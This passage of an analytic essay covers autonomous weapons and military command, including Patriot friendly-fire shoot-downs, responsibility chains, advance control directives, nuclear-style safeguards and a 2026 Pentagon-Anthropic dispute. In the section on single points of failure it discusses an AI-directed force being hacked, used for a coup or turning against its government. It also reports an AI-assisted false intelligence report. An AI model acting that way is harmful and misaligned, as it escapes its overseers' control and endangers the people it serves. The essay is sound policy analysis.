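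On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong before that minute began:

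- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The software's description of a hostile missile covered types from all over the world, when it should have reflected what Iraq had.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

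The British inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The usual label would be "human in the loop", but the software had identified the target and the crew had little else to go on. The inquiry thought the crew would probably have held fire if they had seen the wider picture of the airspace.

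After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode the system could fire any launcher that was ready, and it fired the first one available. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

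The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. None of the games in the earlier sections reproduced this kind of error, in which a setting on somebody else's machine changes the effect of an ordinary order. A designer could easily include it by letting platoons switch their munitions between modes while the brigade's screen still shows the old one.

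*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right if they all relied on the same kind of radar and software.

Each shoot-down is a problem for one side of the dispute over mission command. The Tornado case shows a risk of delegation, because the isolated battery crew knew less than their headquarters. The F/A-18 case shows a risk of central control, because the headquarters was connected to its batteries and intervened, and its order caused the launch.

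The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not the war in Iraq, where it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against sorties, that is only about one wrong engagement in 20,000, and a commander who looks only at that figure will badly underestimate the risk of automatic mode.

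The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. This is difficult because Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement, and because people monitor poorly when nothing is happening. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such mistakes have continued. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recalls that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea after taking it for a Houthi missile.

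Patriot's error rates do not carry over to the platoon's munition, because Patriot defends against fast missiles and the munition hunts for trucks in a forest. The munition's mistakes would probably arise in the same ways, though, since a loose profile, a missing radio or a misunderstood mode could affect either weapon.

### Who answers for the burned truck

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the missile crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

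One inquiry blamed no individual and the other blamed someone close to the launch, but some of the decisions that mattered had been made decades earlier. An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode had borrowed its logic from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot losses as one of its cases to argue that flawed buying and software development contribute to military accidents.

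Decisions about the platoon's munition would be spread out in the same way. Suppose engineers trained its software two years ago, the theatre headquarters approved the launcher profile last month, and the brigade set the search area at nine this morning. The platoon leader launched the munition at 12.30 with a two-hour limit, and at 13.40 it hit a farm truck.

It seems reasonable that whoever set a limit should answer for it. If the headquarters accepted a loose match to catch more launchers, hitting the truck is largely its responsibility. If the platoon leader chose a two-hour limit despite knowing that farmers would return at one o'clock, the platoon leader is at fault. If the software did something that no test had revealed, the question is whether the people who tested and bought it are responsible. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon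 is in service, and wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

But most real cases will involve a little of each. Everyone in the chain may have made a defensible choice, assuming that someone else had left a margin for error.

Under the military-law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders who were not at the scene can still be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes this doctrine as the model for defining human control over autonomous weapons. Its advantages are that officers already understand it and that it focuses on what a commander should have known beforehand, which is the right question for a two-hour flight.

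The doctrine fits imperfectly, though, because a munition cannot commit a crime or be punished for one, and burning a truck by mistake may not be a crime. It works better as a standard of care. A commander who launched again after two unexplained strikes without asking what had gone wrong would clearly fall short of that standard.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders settle responsibility in writing before sending out an autonomous weapon. The idea comes from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives listing the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. An advance control directive would similarly record a commander's decisions for times when the commander cannot reach the weapon or think fast enough to control it.

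First, a team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists puts the system through imagined missions. They slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, so that people can examine each choice, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that people do not lose interest. They use these missions to work out what the system is allowed to do and what should trigger each action.

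The directive then describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It records the commander's goals and how much risk the commander will accept. It also separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised, and specifies what the weapon must record for later review. The commander who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the weapon. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand a summary and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.

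For the forest, the directive might allow attacks on launchers but not on their supply trucks, forbid flights on market days, and require a new signature for any flight longer than an hour. If the munition burned the farm truck, investigators could check whether it had exceeded the directive's limits or whether the limits themselves had been wrong.

Devitt concedes that the medical version often fails. Much evidence shows that advance care directives do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and will not depart from the agreement. This is true, but it is also part of the problem, because the munition will carry out a bad directive exactly, whereas a doctor who sees that a directive does not fit the case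 can call the family.

There are also too many possible situations to discuss one by one. At ten minutes per version, a team would need nine working weeks to discuss all 2,187 versions of UNIDIR's apartment scenario, even with the weapon in only one role. The team will have to group similar versions, and may overlook a dangerous one because it resembles the others in its group.

A more basic objection is that people should control each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe how the British organisation Article 36 argued for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. A directive, by contrast, covers a class of attacks and may be signed days before anyone sees a particular target. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues instead that armed forces may permissibly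 use some weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. The two positions are closest when a person can foresee nearly everything that matters, as in a torpedo attack on a known type of warship far from other traffic, and furthest apart over farmland, where a person can foresee much less.

A signature also does not prove that anybody thought about the contents. By Devitt's own conditions, commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the relevant facts and can foresee the consequences. A platoon leader who receives a forty-page directive an hour before launch, with no figures on how often the munition mistakes trucks for launchers, does not meet these conditions. The document would then make it easier to find somebody to blame without making that person more morally responsible.

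A directive might have saved the Tornado. A team writing one would have had to list the Iraqi missiles the battery should expect, and would probably have noticed that the software described missiles far too broadly. The team might also have asked what a crew without its communications equipment should do. A directive would have been less likely to save the F/A-18, unless somebody had thought to simulate a headquarters saying "ready" to a battery in automatic mode.

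## What changes for political leaders

With autonomous munitions, more depends on decisions that political leaders already make, such as which weapons to buy and what the rules of engagement permit. A soldier who checks every vehicle can make up for a careless rule, but a munition without a radio link applies the rule as written. Heads of government rarely choose individual targets such as rocket launchers, so autonomous munitions don't take that choice away from them.

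### What leaders decide before the shot

A government that authorises a type of autonomous weapon also accepts that some of its attacks will be mistaken. At the rates in the earlier example of 100 contacts, with a radio link that works half the time, a minister who allows unsupervised flights in a campaign with 5,000 contacts can expect 3,600 attacks on valid targets and 50 mistaken ones. A minister who requires human approval can expect 1,710 and 5. Nobody can predict which farm trucks will be hit, but the first minister has in effect accepted 45 more mistaken attacks in return for 1,890 more on valid targets, or, if the minister never saw the figures, whoever wrote the proposal made that choice.

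Rules of engagement also have to settle more in advance. For example, a munition that has lost its link cannot receive permission to exceed the non-combatant casualty threshold. Leaders who want to keep the threshold have to turn it into limits that the munition can apply by itself, such as no flights over villages or on market days.

In a crisis, leaders may also have to decide whether weapons already at sea or in the air can switch to a more autonomous mode. A commander will probably ask for the switch when the enemy starts to jam the links to the weapons. If the leader refuses, the weapons may be useless when the commander needs them, but agreeing could make it impossible to call them off. Leaders could settle the conditions for the switch in peacetime, when they have time to think, although an enemy who learned the conditions could trigger the switch on purpose.

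Recalling the weapons is the hardest of these decisions to put off, because an order to stop reaches only weapons that can receive it. In the earlier example of a ceasefire agreed at noon, a munition launched just before the order reached the platoon at 12.40 could attack until 14.40, so ministers should either start the ceasefire at 14.40 or warn the other side. They could not delay a ceasefire for the weeks that submarine drones stay out. *Postmodern Warfare*, an online discussion, raises the worry that officials who design a machine in a quiet office may forget to give it any reason to stop, whereas frightened soldiers sometimes end a fight by running away.

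### One strike, from purchase to the evening news

The times in this table are invented, and follow the munition that burned the farm truck.

| Time | What happens | Who can still prevent the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | Engineers train the software, and the government buys the munition | Ministers, officials and engineers |
| A month before | The government permits flights without a link, and the theatre headquarters approves the launcher profile | The government and the headquarters |
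| 09.00 | The brigade sets the search area | The brigade and everyone above it |
| 12.30 | The platoon leader launches the munition for two hours | Anyone who can reach the platoon in time |
| 12.35 | Jamming cuts the link | Nobody from now on |
| 20 seconds before 13.40 | The sensor detects a vehicle, and the software compares it with the profile | Nobody |
| 13.40 | The munition hits the truck | Nobody |
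| Evening | The head of government sees a villager's video | Nobody |

Even with a perfect link, the 20 seconds the munition takes would be too short to consult the head of government. The question would have to pass from the platoon through the brigade, the theatre headquarters and the strategic command to the capital. If each of these four steps took two minutes each way, getting an answer would take 16 minutes.

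Faster messages would not help much, because the head of government would receive too many of them. If 200 munitions each met ten vehicles in an afternoon, that would mean 2,000 requests for a decision. States maintain special communications so that a leader can decide on a nuclear attack at short notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a leader may have only minutes if the plan is to launch on warning of an incoming attack, but days or weeks in other cases. A government can prepare like this for one decision that may never be needed, but not for a separate decision about every vehicle.

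There will sometimes be time to consult political leaders before a strike. A munition with a working link can circle above a parked launcher while somebody asks for permission, and a strike on a bridge can wait a day. But leaders don't know when the link will fail, so they have to decide beforehand what the munition may do if nobody can ask them.

### Leaders who meddle

Better communications have tempted leaders to micromanage before. President Lyndon Johnson reviewed bombing targets in North Vietnam over Tuesday lunches, and *Postmodern Warfare* describes how American commanders of the 1960s, equipped with better radios, tried to direct their units from helicopters. Simonetti and Tripodi's fear that generals will direct squads applies to politicians as well. Autonomous weapons also remove an obstacle to meddling, because they carry out foolish instructions from the capital that a platoon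 leader might soften or quietly ignore.

Presidents can interfere with autonomous weapons without picking targets. The usual argument against the fear that they will pick targets is that they have too little time, and it is a good one. Giving one minute to each target that US forces struck in the 2026 war on Iran would have taken a president nine days without sleep. But changing how closely a shape must match the stored profile before a munition attacks takes less effort than choosing a single bridge to bomb, and it affects every munition that carries the profile.

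Voters expect some of this interference. If the farm truck burns and ministers then limit every flight to twenty minutes, they are doing their job. The danger is greater when they change a setting without understanding it, for example by loosening the target match to destroy more launchers without asking how many more trucks will burn.

### Leaders who cannot keep up

Other writers expect leaders to lose control. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, sorts military systems by their autonomy. At the highest level of autonomy, strategic oversight no longer happens at the moment of an attack, and authority lies with the institutions that test the system and set its limits. An article in War on the Rocks considers the extreme case of an automatic nuclear device that nobody can stop once it is activated. Whether a crisis escalated would then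 depend on goals programmed earlier, even if the leaders on both sides now wanted peace.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that leaders do not want to give such decisions away, authoritarian leaders least of all. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons. This argument is convincing about nuclear weapons but much less so about the forest. A ruler who would never let a machine start a nuclear war may still let one choose which truck to attack, because one truck seems unimportant until it is destroyed. In RAND's East Asia game, the conflict grew out of attacks on machines, and whoever ordered those attacks probably thought they were minor.

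That game's escalation also took days or weeks, so speed may not be the main reason leaders lose control. A leader with plenty of time can still act on a machine's mistake. This nearly happened in spring 2026 with the Chinese ship mentioned earlier (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). Officials found the error in the AI-assisted intelligence report shortly before forces were due to board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

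So people had time to check, and did, but only just. Keating (2026) uses the case in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* to show the limits of keeping a human in the loop. People who defend that safeguard often think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer, but a president reading an intelligence report may not know that a chatbot helped write it.

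### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders lose support at home when soldiers die, which is one reason they avoid wars. If machines do the dangerous work, leaders have fewer deaths to explain and legislators have less reason to object. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits wars that Congress has not approved, partly because American forces faced little danger. A government with a large autonomous force could make that argument more often.

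Air power and remotely piloted drones had already made some wars nearly free of risk for one side. Much of the bombing in Libya, for example, came from aircraft with pilots aboard. Autonomy extends this low risk to places where the enemy can jam remote controls, but it protects only the people whom the machines replace. An enemy who loses a port to drones can fire missiles at a crewed base or a city, and a leader who forgets this will misjudge the harm the war could do. Caution about casualties can also do harm, such as when a government stands by during a massacre because it fears losing its own troops.

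Uncrewed forces might also make clashes more common but each one less dangerous, as CNAS suggested. Whether war becomes more likely depends on the size of each change. Suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed ships, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). If uncrewed craft reduce the chance to 2 per cent per clash, the yearly risk is about the same with ten clashes, at 18 per cent, but rises to 33 per cent with twenty. Leaders would have to start about five times as many clashes before the advantage disappeared.

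The games provide little evidence on whether autonomous weapons make leaders more willing to start fighting, because most of them begin after a crisis has started. In the Atlantic Council's game, Blue sent drones into waters where it would not risk its submarines, which shows how commanders behave once they are fighting. To test leaders' willingness to start, a designer would have to give several cabinets the same dispute, some with a crewed force and others with an uncrewed one, and let them choose to stay out.

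### Nobody left to refuse

Anyone who gives an illegal order needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that armed forces could lose this protection as they automate. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, published the paper in October.

Subordinates in the chain of command nearly always obey orders, because the army would fall apart if they didn't, but they keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one and refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". They can therefore stop a corrupt order from the top before it is carried out.

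Torges expects machines to replace people from the bottom up. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft under its pilot's direction. They take the place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused. Next, a lead drone could take an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and divide the work among a swarm, and another machine could direct several swarms. In the extreme case, only the person at the top is left, and the whole force does whatever that person orders.

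A single fault or takeover can then affect the whole force. A foreign enemy could hack it, a leader or a few insiders could use it for a coup, and the AI system itself could make a catastrophic error or turn against the government. Torges points out that the risk grows well before the extreme case, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With two officers it falls to 19 per cent, and with none to zero. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions are not independent, and one refusal may only cause a delay. But even a few hours can give a court, a parliament or another general time to find out about the order.

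Human refusal is admittedly a poor safeguard. Soldiers have carried out many plainly illegal orders, and some have committed crimes that nobody ordered. An army that has automated most of its work also looks distant, since each drone at Fort Polk in April 2026 needed its own operator. But a coup may require only enough force to hold a few buildings in the capital, so the danger could arrive long before then.

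### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already give a few people control of overwhelming force, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from the way states control them. One is integrity of command, which means that forces act only on genuine orders. Units check a cryptographic code, and engineers protect the systems that carry orders from tampering. These measures stop hackers from impersonating a general, but they don't prevent units from carrying out a coup that a real general orders.

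Containment limits the damage when an attacker gets in. It means that no person or machine can direct more than part of the force, and that the parts do not all share the same weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over any one control system. If a single system directs everything, the chance of losing the whole force is 5 per cent. If ten independent systems each direct a tenth of it, the chance of losing more than half is about three in a million. But if all ten run software with the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can take over all of them, and the chance of losing the whole force is 5 per cent again. Buying one excellent system for the whole force would be cheaper, so leaders may not adopt containment even though they have good reason to want it.

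Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. Either more than one party must agree before the force can act, or units further down refuse orders that fail a narrow test, such as whether they are legal. Of these safeguards, only this one would stop a head of government's properly authenticated order to arrest the opposition.

Torges argues that leaders will readily pay for integrity and containment, because both protect their own control, but that soundness restricts the leader, who usually has to agree to it. Leaders may therefore resist soundness. An American president, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anybody else's consent, and two-person rules apply mainly to the people who carry out the order. Nuclear states are therefore a better model for authenticating orders than for checking the person who gives them.

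Leaders also have good reasons to object to requiring a second person's agreement or using software that can refuse orders. The second person may be dead or out of contact when an attack comes, and the software may refuse the wrong orders. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* lists as an open question whether machines could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or while an adversary tries to mislead them. For example, if a munition was programmed not to attack anything beside a red cross, an enemy would soon paint red crosses next to its own launchers.

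Armed forces can also come to see refusal to fire as a defect. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* recalls the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which the military replaces its missile officers with a computer because they failed to turn their keys during a simulated strike. A real ministry could reason the same way after an exercise in which its officers refused to fire.

A rule that two parties must agree would probably be easiest to accept for operations inside a country's own borders, where the danger of a coup is greatest and an hour's delay usually matters less than it would against incoming missiles.

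### US policy and a new command

US policy already handles autonomy largely through advance authorisation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose current version appears to date from January 2023, requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The administration of the day therefore decides how much judgement is "appropriate".

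*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued for updating the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision by early December.

The United States has moved faster on organisation. In June, President Trump told the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then created a manager for uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent 2026, *Internal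 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Combatant commands answer directly to the defence secretary. If the new command directs most autonomous weapons itself, control over them will move closer to the single point that worries Torges. Control will stay more dispersed if the command instead trains units and hands them to regional commanders.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

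In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over whether a supplier may forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March, he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

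Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of the company as unlawful retaliation for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's main designation, which was made under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

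Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington ruling concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so it does not settle whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful. But Hegseth's argument shows how a leader may react to refusals built into a system. The Pentagon considers a model that might decline an order in battle a danger, whatever the reason.

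Anthropic's terms are also broader than an officer's right to refuse a plainly illegal order, because they rule out a whole category of uses, including lawful ones. Critics can fairly object that voters did not choose Anthropic to set limits on the army. But under the Pentagon's alternative, "any lawful use", the department that wants to use the model would usually also be the first to judge what is lawful.

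### After the Geneva conference

The 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave their group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide after that whether it should be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a treaty mandate. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons.

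Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour of binding rules, though Jurist more cautiously describes them as supporting such rules or open to negotiating them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) is less impressed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. During the conference, the Red Cross appealed to states to preserve meaningful human control (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Afterwards, it regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

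A mandate to draft a text goes further than a mandate to hold talks, but states will still need to adopt the text under the same consensus rule. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
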